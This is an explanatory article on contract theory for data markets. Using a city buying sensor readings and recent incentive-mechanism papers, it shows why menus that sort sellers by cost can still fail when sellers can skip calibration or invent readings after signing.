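# Moral hazard after signing: why contracts that sort data sellers correctly can still fail to secure good data

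## How do a hidden type and a hidden action differ?

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things. In its standard case, a principal pays an agent to do a task. In a market for data, the principal is the buyer and the agent is the seller, which may be a person, a firm or the owner of a device that collects or produces the data. The buyer may not know what kind of seller it is dealing with, and it may not see how the seller works after they sign. Economists call the losses from the first problem adverse selection and the losses from the second moral hazard. A payment scheme can eliminate adverse selection and leave moral hazard unchanged.

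Suppose a city wants daily readings of fine-particle pollution from streets where it has no monitors, and several hundred residents already own sensors. Some owners keep the sensor on a balcony and can look after it in minutes, while others have to pay someone to climb onto a roof. A properly calibrated reading, from a sensor whose drift has been corrected against a reference instrument, costs a low-cost owner $1 and a high-cost owner $2. The city knows that about half the owners are in each group, but not which ones. An owner's cost is a hidden type, meaning a fact about the seller that the seller knows before signing and the buyer does not.

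After signing, every owner also has choices that the city cannot watch. Low-cost and high-cost owners alike can calibrate, or skip calibration and save half of the cost, or leave the sensor in a drawer and type in plausible numbers, which costs nothing. What the owner does here is a hidden action. The events run in this order:

1. Each owner learns its own cost.
2. The city offers one or more contracts, each naming a number of readings and a payment.
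3. The owner picks a contract or stays out.
4. The owner does the work, skimps on it or invents the results.
5. The owner, who alone sees what the sensor shows, delivers a file of readings.
6. The city pays what the contract lays down.

Adverse selection starts at step 1 and causes harm at step 3, where the owner chooses with knowledge that the city lacks. Moral hazard enters at step 4. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in the standard textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, draw a separate timeline for each problem. Under adverse selection, the agent discovers its type, receives an offer, and accepts or refuses. Under moral hazard, the agent accepts an offer and then decides whether to make an effort, and the outcome depends partly on chance. The city faces the first timeline and then the second.

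Moral hazard is behaviour after signing, so how a misdeed is classified depends on when it happens. If an owner invented a season of readings last year and now offers the city the finished file, the file's quality is a hidden type, because the inventing was over before the parties met. If the city contracts for next season's readings and the owner invents those, the invention is a hidden action.

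Laffont and Martimort point to a deeper difference in the source of the buyer's uncertainty. Under adverse selection, the uncertainty comes from outside the contract, since half of the owners are low-cost whatever the city offers. Under moral hazard, the contract helps create the uncertainty, because the share of invented readings depends on how much the city pays and on what terms. The city therefore cannot simply extend its method for sorting types to actions. The choice of a contract at step 3 can reveal an owner's cost, which already exists, but not a skipped calibration, which has not happened yet.

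### Where the distinction came from

Both problems are much older than their names. Laffont and Martimort find a hidden action in Adam Smith, who reported French landlords' complaint that sharecroppers used the master's cattle for carting, where the tenant kept all the profit, instead of ploughing, where the landlord took a share. Statisticians also met these problems early, in settings closer to the sale of data. By the same account, Whittle in 1954 and Hill in 1960 understood that the quality an inspector finds in a factory sample depends on how much care the producer chose to take. Between 1952 and 1971, Good, McCarthy and Savage looked for payment formulas under which forecasters do best by announcing the probabilities they really believe.

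*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic treatment of a hidden type. The owner of a used car knows its quality, while buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price. Above 2, every owner sells, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No trade therefore happens at any price, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, dates the work to 1966–67 and traces it to an old question among horse traders, whether to want a horse that its owner wants to sell.

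No one in that model does anything to change a car's quality. The 1970 paper does mention one deliberate act, merchants in Indian bazaars mixing stones into rice, but they do this before the customer arrives, so to the customer it is a property of the rice. In a footnote, Akerlof distinguished his subject from that of Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care, which had stressed moral hazard.

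In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) uses the names hidden action and hidden information because the older terms, moral hazard and adverse selection, come from insurance and fit only special cases. In a hidden action problem, the principal cannot observe the action directly, and the action influences the outcome without fully determining it. Otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. Arrow's examples include a doctor's diligence, fire insurance that makes people less careful and can even make arson profitable, and a polluter whose conduct society cannot fully monitor. The city's readings meet both conditions, since a strange number may come from a passing lorry, a drifting sensor or an owner who made it up.

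*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models hidden action in the mathematical form that concerns a data buyer most. The problem is that individual actions cannot be observed "and hence contracted upon". The principal chooses a rule that ties pay to the outcome. The agent must be willing to accept the rule, and the action must be the one the agent would choose under it. If actions were visible, the second condition would be unnecessary and the parties could reach the first-best solution. Because actions are hidden, they get only a second-best. In one worked example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks. Under the best contract, the expected run is 1 unit of time when effort is visible, but only one half when effort is hidden and pay depends on the running time, because stronger incentives would put more risk on a repairman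 who dislikes risk.

### The benchmark in which nothing is hidden

We measure the city's losses against the first-best, the outcome when nothing is hidden. Suppose q calibrated readings from one owner are worth 6q − q²/40 dollars to the city, so that each further reading adds a little less than the one before, and invented readings are worth nothing. In the first-best, the city buys from each owner until the next reading is worth just what it costs to produce, where 6 − q/20 equals the owner's cost. It buys 100 readings from a low-cost owner and 80 from a high-cost one. It pays each owner only its cost, so it pays the low-cost owner $100 and comes out $250 ahead, and it pays the high-cost owner $160 and comes out $160 ahead. The contract also requires calibration, and nobody skips it because the city would see any breach and could have it punished. In this benchmark, as Laffont and Martimort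 stress, delegating the task costs the buyer nothing beyond the cost of the work.

When only the cost is hidden, the city posts both contracts and hopes that each owner will take the one meant for them. A low-cost owner would make no profit on 100 readings for $100. The same owner would make $80 on 80 readings for $160, since they cost $80 to produce, and so takes the smaller contract. Every reading is genuine, but the city has overpaid for fewer readings than it wanted.

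If only the action is hidden instead, the city knows that this owner is low-cost and offers $100 for 100 readings, but it can't see whether the owner takes them. The owner types in 100 made-up numbers and keeps the $100. The city gets nothing of value, even though it knew the owner's type.

### Three conditions and two names

Contract theorists write the requirements of a scheme as constraints, which are inequalities that the payments must satisfy. The individual rationality constraint requires that a seller expect to do at least as well by signing as by staying out. If t is the payment for q readings, c is the seller's cost per reading and staying out is worth nothing, this means t − cq ≥ 0. Arrow preferred the newer label "participation constraint" because the older one, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is easy to misread. The constraint ensures only that the seller signs,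 and a seller who plans to invent every reading gains more from signing than an honest one, who has to pay to collect the data.

Incentive compatibility means that a seller does best by behaving as the mechanism intends. The city wants the owner to pick the right contract at step 3 and to do the work at step 4, and each of these has its own inequality.

The truth-telling constraint says that each type does best by choosing the contract meant for it. Write the low-cost owner's contract as q₁ readings for t₁ dollars and the high-cost owner's as q₂ readings for t₂. Then the constraint is a pair of inequalities:

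t₁ − 1·q₁ ≥ t₂ − 1·q₂ for the low-cost owner,

t₂ − 2·q₂ ≥ t₁ − 2·q₁ for the high-cost owner.

A seller who chooses the contract meant for its type counts as telling the truth, even without stating that type. The benchmark contracts fail the first inequality, because its left side is 0 and its right side is 80. A menu, which is a list of contracts the seller chooses from, can satisfy both inequalities if the buyer leaves the low-cost owner some profit. That profit is an information rent, meaning money the buyer must give up because of what the seller knows or can hide.

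The obedience constraint says that, having signed, the seller does best by taking the action that the contract asks for. Laffont and Martimort call it the moral hazard incentive constraint. Suppose that the city can later run some imperfect test on the file and pays H if the file passes and L if it fails. Let p be the chance of passing when the owner has calibrated, r the chance when the owner has not, and k the cost of calibrating. For an owner who cares only about the average payment, the constraint is

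pH + (1 − p)L − k ≥ rH + (1 − r)L,

which simplifies to (p − r)(H − L) ≥ k. The gap between the two payments, multiplied by the difference that care makes to the chance of passing, has to cover the cost of care. If calibrating costs a low-cost owner $50 over the season and raises the chance of passing from 40 to 90 per cent, the two payments must lie at least $100 apart.

The truth-telling inequalities compare contracts on the assumption that the owner does the work. Their terms 1·q and 2·q are the costs of actually producing the readings. The obedience inequality compares ways of working under a single contract, so proving one kind of inequality does not show whether the other holds.

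Much of the confusion in this field comes from using "incentive compatible" for both hidden types and hidden actions. Laffont and Martimort apply the term to menus of contracts in their chapter on adverse selection, and two chapters later to payments that induce effort. Arrow uses it for problems of hidden information. Chapter headings make the meaning clear in a textbook, but a paper on buying data has no such headings. If it calls its scheme incentive compatible, it may have shown only that sellers pick the right contract, while readers assume that sellers will also work carefully. The general theory covers both problems. Its central result, the revelation principle, holds that any way of organising an exchange has an equivalent in which the informed parties report what they know to a planner, who then recommends actions. In this full sense, a scheme is incentive compatible only if no party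 can gain by misreporting, ignoring the recommendation, or doing both.

### Seeing and proving

A buyer can know that a seller has cheated and still be unable to act on it. If a city engineer visits an owner and finds the sensor in a drawer, both know the readings are false, but there is no photograph or witness, and the owner will deny it. The cheating is observable, because both parties know about it, but not verifiable, because neither can prove it to whoever enforces the contract. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a variable is verifiable if the parties can write enforceable contracts on it.

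In the basic model of Laffont and Martimort the quantity delivered and the payment are both observable and verifiable, and the contract rests on them. A data buyer can usually verify the quantity too. It can show how many readings arrived and when. Whether they describe the air is another matter, so that a contract for 100 readings is, as far as enforcement goes, a contract for 100 numbers. (For $100 a city will hardly go to court anyway.)

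Laffont and Martimort treat non-verifiability as a third problem alongside hidden action and hidden knowledge, and in principle it is the mildest. Suppose the buyer and seller both know the seller's true cost but the court does not. The court can ask each of them separately and cancel the deal if their answers differ. Neither then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. In the simplest version, the two can also settle on both reporting a high cost when it is low, but the court can rule this out by designing its penalties for disagreement more carefully. The method doesn't work for a hidden action because it needs both parties to know the same thing, and only the seller knows what the seller did.

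### What the seller learns after signing

Private information can also arise during the contract. An owner who was honest about their costs when signing, and who has calibrated the sensor properly and kept it running, can still misreport what it shows. For example, the sensor might show 80 micrograms per cubic metre, and the owner, hoping to sell the flat, might report 30. Arrow treats these as a separate kind of case, in which the agent acts on an observation that the principal does not share. The principal may therefore see the act (here, the report) without knowing whether it was the right one.

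The literature does not agree on how to classify information that the agent learns privately after signing. Laffont and Martimort list a tenant farmer who alone observes the weather among their examples of adverse selection, although in their basic timeline the agent learns its type before the offer. Holmstrom instead extends the model of hidden action. After the parties have fixed the payment rule, the agent receives a private signal about the task and then chooses an action, and the condition on the agent's choice must hold separately for every signal the agent might receive. In the city's case, the contract therefore asks the owner to follow a rule, which is to measure and then report whatever the instrument shows. Reporting 80 must be the owner's best choice after seeing 80, and reporting 12 must be the best choice after seeing 12. For a data buyer, the date of signing is the more useful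 dividing line. It makes misreporting a form of moral hazard, because the owner's choice of contract at step 3 cannot reveal what the owner will first see at step 5.

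## What does a menu of data contracts guarantee?

The city can stop low-cost owners from taking the contract meant for high-cost ones by adjusting the payments until each owner prefers the right contract. Economists call this screening. Suppose the city wants 100 readings from each low-cost owner and 40 from each high-cost owner. (The first-best number for a high-cost owner was 80, and the derivation will show why the city asks for half as many.) The city needs the smallest payments at which every owner signs and picks the contract meant for them.

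### From four conditions to two

Write θ for the seller's cost per reading, as Laffont and Martimort do, so that the profit is t − θq, with θ₁ for the low cost and θ₂ for the high one. As before, the low-cost owner's contract is q₁ readings for t₁ dollars and the high-cost owner's is q₂ for t₂. The menu has to satisfy two individual rationality constraints (1 and 2) and two truth-telling constraints (3 and 4):

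1. t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ 0, so that the low-cost owner signs.
2. t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ 0, so that the high-cost owner signs.
3. t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ t₂ − θ₁q₂, so that the low-cost owner does not prefer the small contract.
4. t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ t₁ − θ₂q₁, so that the high-cost owner does not prefer the large one.

Only inequalities 2 and 3 limit the city. Both owners would receive the same payment for the small contract, but the low-cost owner would save θ₂ − θ₁ on each of the q₂ readings and so earn (θ₂ − θ₁)q₂ more. If a high-cost owner at least breaks even on the small contract, a low-cost owner makes money on it. Inequality 3 requires the large contract to be at least as profitable for the low-cost owner, so inequality 1 also holds.

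The city also wants to pay as little as it can. If the high-cost owner were making a profit, the city could cut both payments by the same amount. Both sides of 3 and 4 would fall equally, and no owner would change contract. The city can keep cutting until the high-cost owner just breaks even, which gives t₂ = θ₂q₂. It can then lower t₁ until the low-cost owner is indifferent between the two contracts, which gives

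t₁ = θ₁q₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁)q₂.

Theorists say that these two constraints bind, meaning that they hold with equality and stop the buyer from paying less.

The remaining condition is inequality 4. At these payments its left side is zero and its right side is (θ₂ − θ₁)(q₂ − q₁), which is zero or less as long as the low-cost owner's contract is the larger one. Adding 3 and 4 gives the same requirement whatever the payments are, so no menu can ask more of the high-cost owner than of the low-cost one and still have each choose correctly. Only the low-cost owner is tempted to take the other's contract, because its payment has to cover the higher cost. A high-cost owner who took the large contract would have to do more work at a price set for an owner with lower costs.

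### The menu in numbers

With costs of $1 and $2 per reading and deliveries of 100 and 40, the formulas give t₂ = 2 × 40 = $80 and t₁ = 100 + 1 × 40 = $140. Each owner then faces these profits:

| Choice | Low-cost owner | High-cost owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readings for $140 | $40 | −$60 |
| 40 readings for $80 | $40 | $0 |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 |

All four inequalities hold. The low-cost owner spends $100 to earn $140, and a $40 profit is better than staying out. The high-cost owner spends $80 to earn $80, which is no worse than staying out. If the low-cost owner took the small contract, 40 readings would cost $40 and bring in $80, the same $40 profit, so the owner would gain nothing by switching. If the high-cost owner took the large contract, 100 readings would cost $200 and bring in $140, a loss of $60.

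Neither payment can be lower. At $139 the low-cost owner would make $39 on the large contract and switch to the small one. At $79 the high-cost owner would lose a dollar and stay out. Laffont and Martimort note that a tiny extra payment turns the two ties into strict preferences. If the city offered $143 and $82, for example, every owner would earn more by choosing correctly.

The low-cost owner's $40 is an information rent, equal to the $1 difference in cost per reading multiplied by the 40 readings in the high-cost owner's contract. The payments also amount to a price schedule of $2 for each of the first 40 readings and $1 for each of the next 60. High-cost owners stop after 40 readings because the price then drops below their cost.

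### Why the city asks for only 40

The rent depends on the size of the small contract, not the large one, so the city still buys the first-best quantity of 100 from low-cost owners. But each extra reading it asks of high-cost owners adds $1 to what it pays every low-cost owner. Laffont and Martimort describe the buyer's problem as a trade-off between efficiency and extracting rent, and the best compromise depends on how common each type of owner is.

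Suppose a survey shows that two thirds of the owners are low-cost, instead of the half that the city first assumed. At 40 readings, one more reading from a high-cost owner is worth 6 − 40/20 = $4 to the city and costs $2 to produce, a gain of $2. But there are two low-cost owners for every high-cost owner, and the city must now pay each of them another dollar. That $2 cancels the gain, so 40 is the best quantity to buy from each high-cost owner. If only half the owners were low-cost, the same calculation would give 60. If four fifths or more were low-cost, it would give zero, and the city would do best to buy only from low-cost owners, at cost.

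If the readings are genuine, the menu leaves the city with an average of $180 per owner, compared with $160 under the uncorrected benchmark contracts and $220 under the first-best. The city could not narrow the gap to the first-best with a longer menu or an interview about costs, because the revelation principle implies that, with two types of owner, no such arrangement beats the best menu of two contracts.

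The city needs to know which costs are possible among the owners and how common each one is, but not any individual owner's cost. If the high cost were really $2.10, fulfilling the small contract would cost a high-cost owner $84, and none would sign for $80.

### The same menu for industrial sensors

Engineers have carried this structure over to sensing almost unchanged. Wen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Diffusion-based Incentive Mechanism for Generative AI-driven Digital Twins*, consider a server that maintains a digital twin, a virtual replica of a factory that has to keep up with the real one. The server buys sensing data from devices in the factory. A device's type, ψ, is its level of sensing and communication, which depends mainly on its equipment and algorithms. The server cannot see an individual device's level, but it can estimate from past records how many devices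 there are at each level. It offers a menu in which item k pairs an amount of data ŝₖ with a reward rₖ. A device of type k that takes its own item gets a utility of

ρψₖrₖ − cŝₖ − c₀,

where c is the cost of each unit of data, c₀ is an additional cost such as energy, and ρ is a fixed weight. Here the type multiplies the reward, whereas in the textbook it multiplies the quantity. Dividing by ρψₖ removes the difference, because the utility becomes rₖ − (c/ρψₖ)ŝₖ, less a small constant. This is t − θq with c/ρψₖ in the place of θ, so a device with a high level behaves just as a low-cost owner does.

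The server adds up ϑg(ŝₖ) − rₖ over the devices, weighting each type by its share. The factor ϑ converts data into revenue, and each additional unit of data raises g by less, much as the city's extra readings lose value. Wen and colleagues impose the two familiar constraints. Individual rationality requires ρψₖrₖ − cŝₖ − c₀ ≥ 0 for every type. The truth-telling constraint, which they call incentive compatibility, requires ρψₖrₖ − cŝₖ ≥ ρψₖrₙ − cŝₙ for every other item n on the menu.

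Wen and colleagues simulate ten devices of two types. The lower level lies between 50 and 100 and the higher between 200 and 250, while c lies between 25 and 35 and ϑ between 10 and 15. A case this small can be solved by hand. At the midpoints of these ranges, with equal numbers of each type, the textbook formulas give about 3,160 units of data for a high-level device and 127 for a low-level one, whose first-best amount is 352. The distortion falls on the same type as in the city's menu, for the same reason. They prefer to train a reinforcement-learning algorithm to generate the contracts because, they argue, hand derivations must be redone whenever conditions change.

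Wen and colleagues report the algorithm's training reward, the utilities of the server and the devices, and the carbon emissions from training. The menu earned more than random contracts and less than contracts written with full knowledge of the devices' types. Compared with four other learning algorithms, theirs gave the devices the highest average utility and the server a high one, though not the highest. This is a mixed result for a buyer, because profit left to sellers reduces its own. Removing less useful parts of the network cut training emissions by 99 per cent. All the economic results come from putting contract terms into the utility formulas, and no simulated device sends bad data. Yet Wen and colleagues motivate the scheme with devices that withhold good data or "maliciously provide harmful data", which they classify as adverse selection. If a device does this after signing, it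 is a hidden action, and the device's utility formula does not include that choice.

### More types, and more recent menus

*Contract-Theoretic Semantic Abstraction for Covert Communication in LAENets* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to drones that send processed images to a base station while hiding their transmissions from a listener. A drone's type combines its battery and storage capacity, weighted equally, and each contract in the menu pairs a required service quality with a reward.

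With K types there are K(K − 1) truth-telling constraints, but Liu and colleagues reduce them to comparisons between neighbouring types, together with the participation of the lowest type. Their formula for the cheapest rewards follows the same pattern as the city's price schedule. The buyer pays for the lowest requirement at the costliest type's rate and for each further step at the rate of the type whose requirement adds it, so rents accumulate from the highest-cost type to the lowest. If a third group of owners had a cost of $1.50 and the city wanted 60 readings from each, it would pay them $80 for the first 40 readings and $30 for the next 20, or $110 in all. A low-cost owner would then receive $150 for 100 readings, because the middle contract would give that owner a profit of $50.

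The truth-telling constraints ensure only that each drone, or UAV, prefers the menu item meant for it. Liu and colleagues write that these constraints can "guarantee that each UAV provides high-quality" service, but that quality depends on a separate assumption that the base station can verify how much of each image the drone has kept.

Similar menus are common in federated learning, where many data owners train a shared model without handing over their data. The review *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) identifies contract theory as the most common approach when a central server runs the training. In *Carpe Diem* (2025), each item on the menu specifies an effort, a joining time and a reward, so effort is a term of the contract, like the number of readings in the city's menu. The proof again shows that if the lowest type just breaks even, every other type is willing to sign.

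*A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (Tan, Tang and Yu, 2025) points out that unforeseen circumstances may also leave an owner unable to fulfil a contract after signing it, yet existing schemes generally keep the contract fixed until the task is finished. It proposes contracts that the parties can renegotiate. *LMM-Incentive* (2025) surveys contracts for data, content and services in wireless networks and concludes that the works it reviews do not address adverse selection and moral hazard together.

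### Bidding instead of choosing

A buyer offering a menu must know the possible costs beforehand. In a reverse auction, the sellers name their prices and the buyer picks among them, so competition helps reveal costs and holds down the information rent. Lee, in *Sell Your Experiences*, designed an early auction of this kind to get enough people to sell sensor data from their phones. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, designed one in which each user names the lowest price they would accept. That auction is "truthful", meaning that each user "maximizes its utility by reporting its true cost" (review in the MMTC R-Letter, 2013).

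An auction can get honest bids by letting a seller's bid decide whether the seller wins, but not how much the seller receives. Suppose the city needs two sets of 40 readings, and four owners have costs of $40, $52, $64 and $80 per set. The city accepts the two lowest bids and pays each winner the lowest losing bid. If all four bid their costs, the first two win and receive $64 each. The owner whose cost is $52 would still receive $64 after bidding $60, and would lose the contract and a $12 profit by bidding $70. The owner whose cost is $64 could win by bidding $50, but would then be paid the lowest losing bid of $52, which is $12 less than the work costs. No owner can do better than bidding their true cost, whatever the others bid.

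Wang, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Quality-aware and Fine-grained Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing*, state the general rule for truthful bidding. A winner must still win after lowering the bid, and must be paid the critical value, the highest bid at which that user would still have won. Each bid contains a declared cost and a set of quality scores, and their definition of "truthful" covers both, so a winner must also still win after declaring higher scores.

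The payment rule alone does not ensure honest reports of quality. In Wang, Tang and colleagues' model, a user's payoff is the payment minus the cost, with no term for the quality delivered. A higher declared score makes winning easier and can only raise the critical value, so exaggerating never hurts the user under this formula. To keep the scores honest, the operator may calculate them itself, as the paper allows, or catch exaggerations when it checks the results before paying. The paper's simulations, which use movement records of San Francisco taxis, compare how much the operator spends under different selection methods.

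*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) shows how much a seller can gain by exaggerating. In the paper's auction, the buyer multiplies each seller's price by the noisiness of its data, measured in simple cases by the variance of a reading, and the lowest score wins. The buyer pays the winner the price per reading at which its score would equal the runner-up's. Suppose one firm has a cost of $1 per reading and a variance of 4, and another has a cost of $2 and a variance of 3. If both bid honestly, their scores are 4 and 6, so the first firm wins and is paid 6/4 = $1.50 per reading. If the buyer's demand for accuracy leads it to buy 100 readings, the firm receives $150 and makes a $50 profit. When the buyer knows both variances, bidding the true cost is always optimal.

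If the buyer has to rely on the firm's word, the firm can claim a variance of 2. Its score falls to 2, its price rises to $3, and the buyer orders only 50 readings because it believes the data is more precise. The firm still earns $150, but its costs are now $50 and its profit is $100. The buyer's squared error doubles. Hu and colleagues address this by testing the delivered data and cancelling payment if it looks noisier than the seller claimed. They prove that sellers then report almost truthfully when the buyer purchases enough data. Even this stronger result concerns a hidden type, because they treat each seller's quality as "fixed and exogenous", so no seller in the model can decide to work less carefully.

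Other recent auctions also handle prices separately from quality. *TRUST-SC* (2026) covers spatial crowdsourcing, in which workers travel to particular places to carry out tasks. Both the workers and the people requesting the tasks submit prices. Before the auction, the mechanism groups the workers and filters them by quality. Neither step uses the prices, so the proof of truthfulness covers only the auction. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), sellers report private costs to a procurement mechanism, while free samples help the buyer form beliefs about the sellers' quality.

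A designer who also wants to govern the work has to add something to the payment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Connectivity-Aware Contract for Incentivizing IoT Devices in Complex Wireless Blockchain*, design contracts for devices that maintain a blockchain, a shared record to which they add blocks of entries. Each contract pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for every block that ends up in the longest chain. In their simulations, these contracts raised the system's utility by 35 per cent over a contract that addressed adverse selection alone.

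The city's menu has no such bonus. Its four inequalities guarantee that an owner of either type who intends to produce every reading does at least as well with the contract meant for that type as with the other contract or with none.

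## Why can a seller who chose the right contract still deliver bad data?

The city's menu sorts owners who do the work. Now suppose that they can invent their readings. Believable numbers have to climb with the morning traffic and drop after rain, so inventing takes a little time, worth 10 cents a reading, and the city cannot tell the result from the real thing. As before, they can also skip calibration, which halves their cost. The menu still pays $140 for 100 readings and $80 for 40, but each owner now has three ways to fill either contract:

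| Choice | Low-cost owner | High-cost owner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 calibrated readings | $40 | −$60 |
| 100 uncalibrated readings | $90 | $40 |
| 100 invented readings | $130 | $130 |
| 40 calibrated readings | $40 | $0 |
| 40 uncalibrated readings | $60 | $40 |
| 40 invented readings | $76 | $76 |

The low-cost owner takes the large contract, as the city hoped, but then delivers invented numbers because inventing them earns $130 and calibrating earns $40. The choice of contract alone would not reveal the problem.

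The high-cost owner chooses the wrong contract. The city relied on the $200 cost of collecting 100 readings to keep this owner away from the large contract. But inventing 100 readings costs only $10, so the high-cost owner takes the large contract too and earns $130, whereas honest work on the small one earns nothing. Because both owners invent their readings, the difference in their collection costs, $1 versus $2 a reading, no longer leads them to choose different contracts.

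The city expected to gain an average of $180 per owner. Instead it loses $140 on each one and learns nothing about their costs. It may notice something is wrong, since it expected a third of the owners to take the small contract and none did. But that doesn't show which owners are inventing data, and every file is the right length.

A longer menu makes the problem worse. Adding a third contract for owners whose cost is $1.50 raises the payment for 100 readings by $10 to $150, and a seller who makes up readings collects the increase too. Any menu that satisfies the truth-telling constraint pays at least as much for each additional reading as the lowest-cost owner spends on it, which is $1 here. A seller who can make up a reading for 10 cents will therefore always want the largest contract.

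### Why the payment cancels

The numbers illustrate a general result. Let x stand for everything on which the contract can make payment depend. For the city, x is the number of readings and the time they arrived. Write T(x) for the payment and C(a, θ) for what it costs a seller of type θ to take action a. A seller prefers working (w) to shirking (s) only if

E[T(x) | w] − C(w, θ) ≥ E[T(x) | s] − C(s, θ),

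where E[T(x) | a] is the average payment that follows action a. This is the obedience constraint in its general form. If the action has no effect on x, the seller can expect the same x after working as after shirking, so the two average payments are equal. They cancel, whatever the payment rule T may be, and leave

C(w, θ) ≤ C(s, θ).

Working costs more than shirking, so the inequality is false for every type of seller. No choice of T can make it true, because T no longer appears in it. The result also holds for a seller who dislikes risk, since the average satisfaction from the payment then cancels instead of the average payment. It is also a special case of the earlier condition for a test, (p − r)(H − L) ≥ k. If invented files pass the test as often as calibrated ones, then p = r, the left side is zero, and no gap between the two payments is large enough.

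Suppose the city reacts to bad data by doubling the payment for the large contract to $280. A low-cost owner now earns $180 by calibrating and $270 by inventing readings, so inventing still pays $90 more. The higher payment does change who signs. Honest owners with costs of up to $2.80 a reading can now take the large contract without losing money. People who own no sensor were already willing to take it, because any payment above $10 covers their costs.

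An auction has the same weakness, and its incentive for honest bidding even works against the buyer. In the earlier reverse auction for two sets of 40 readings, the four owners' costs were $40, $52, $64 and $80. If the two owners with the highest costs decide to invent their readings, a set costs each of them only $4, and each bids $4 because the auction rewards honest bidding. They win, and the city pays each of them the lowest losing bid, $40, for invented readings. Both bid their true costs, but the auction selects the sellers with the lowest costs, and inventing readings costs less than taking them.

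The cancellation argument applies to sellers who weigh only payment and cost. Some owners would never invent a reading at any price, and for them the menu works as intended. If a buyer faces a mixture of the two, the share of genuine readings depends on how many scrupulous owners sign up, and the menu doesn't influence what the others do. Payment affects the others' choice between taking a reading and inventing one only when it depends on something the work changes, such as a measured result or the outcome of a check.

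### Honest and obedient at once

*Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982) sets out a general model of a principal whose agents have private information and also take private actions. The model therefore covers both a seller's choice of contract and the work that follows. It also gave the revelation principle its general form, in which a planner collects reports from the agents and recommends actions to them.

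The model separates what a contract can enforce from what it can only recommend. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, calls the principal's own moves "enforceable or public actions". The city's payment is enforceable, but calibration is a private action, so the city can only recommend it.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves the revelation principle by starting with any scheme in which agents lie and disobey in whatever way suits them best. A trusted mediator could instead ask the agents for the truth, work out how they would have lied and disobeyed, and recommend the actions they would have ended up taking. If an agent had a reason to deceive the mediator, it would also have had a reason to depart from its plan in the original scheme, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was its best.

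In *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024), the incentive constraint requires that an agent who reports truthfully and follows the recommendation do at least as well as one who sends any report and then responds to the recommendation in any way. In the city's case, each owner can choose between two contracts and three ways of working, which gives six options. The city wants the owner to choose the right contract and work honestly. The other five options are honest work on the wrong contract and two ways of cheating on each contract. With two types of owner, the city has ten comparisons to check, and the menu's truth-telling constraint covers only two of them.

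Someone might hope to check truth-telling and obedience one after the other. That fails because of double deviations, in which a seller chooses a contract meant for another type and then also shirks under it. To see how, suppose that something outside the contract, such as the risk of exposure in the local paper, costs a cheating owner $100 on average. The high-cost owner's profits are then:

| | Calibrates every reading | Invents every reading |
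|---|---|---|
| Takes the small contract | $0 | −$24 |
| Takes the large contract | −$60 | $30 |

A high-cost owner who works honestly on the small contract would lose $60 by only switching to the large contract and $24 by only making up the data, but would gain $30 by doing both. A low-cost owner earns $40 by calibrating 100 readings and $30 by inventing them, so that owner has no reason to cheat. A designer who tested the constraints separately would find that truth-telling holds for both types and that obedience holds under each owner's proper contract. Yet every high-cost owner would take the large contract and make up the data.

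The city can stop this only by redesigning the menu. A high-cost owner who takes the large contract and invents must not come out ahead, so t₁ − 0.1q₁ − 100 ≤ 0. The cheapest menu that sorts the owners pays t₁ = q₁ + q₂ for the large contract, which turns the condition into

0.9q₁ + q₂ ≤ 100.

For the existing menu, the left side of the condition is 130. With two thirds of owners at low cost, the best menu that meets the condition is close to 90 readings for $109 and 19 readings for $38. It leaves the city about $175 per owner, compared with $180. Both contracts are smaller, whereas pure screening shrank only the small one. The large one shrinks here because its payment tempts people it was not meant for. If cheating carried no outside cost, the right side of the condition would be zero, and the only menu that met it would buy no data.

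Gottlieb and Moreira (2011), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, find the same effects in a much more general model, in which agents differ in how likely they are to succeed with and without effort. Because effort is hidden, an agent who would do well even when idle can pass for one who does equally well only by working hard. Agents can therefore imitate "distant" types, and the best contract can distort everyone's work, including that of the most productive. Such imitation undermines the shortcut of comparing only neighbouring types, which Liu and colleagues used for their drones. The shortcut is sound when the contract dictates the work, but when sellers can invent data, the highest-cost seller skips the neighbouring contract and chooses the largest.

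### The modern characterisation

Myerson's constraint defines what must hold, but checking it means considering every combination of contract and action for each type, which is a very long list when there are many types. In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) give what they believe to be the first complete characterisation for a broad class of such problems. In their model, an agent with a private level of productivity picks a contract and then privately chooses, at a cost, the distribution of its output. Pay can depend only on the realised output. They show that a mechanism must satisfy both truth-telling and obedience, but that satisfying the two as separate conditions is generally not enough.

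The method is to specify in advance what each type would do after choosing each contract. This makes it possible to replace the long list with a condition on totals. As an agent's productivity rises gradually from a lower level to its true one, each increase lowers its costs, and lowers them more if the agent is doing more costly work. The condition compares an agent who takes the right contract at every level with one who keeps the lower type's contract throughout and chooses its own work. The first agent's total saving must be at least as large as the second's. In pure screening, the second agent would have to do the work that the contract prescribed, and the condition would reduce to the familiar rule that more productive types take on more.

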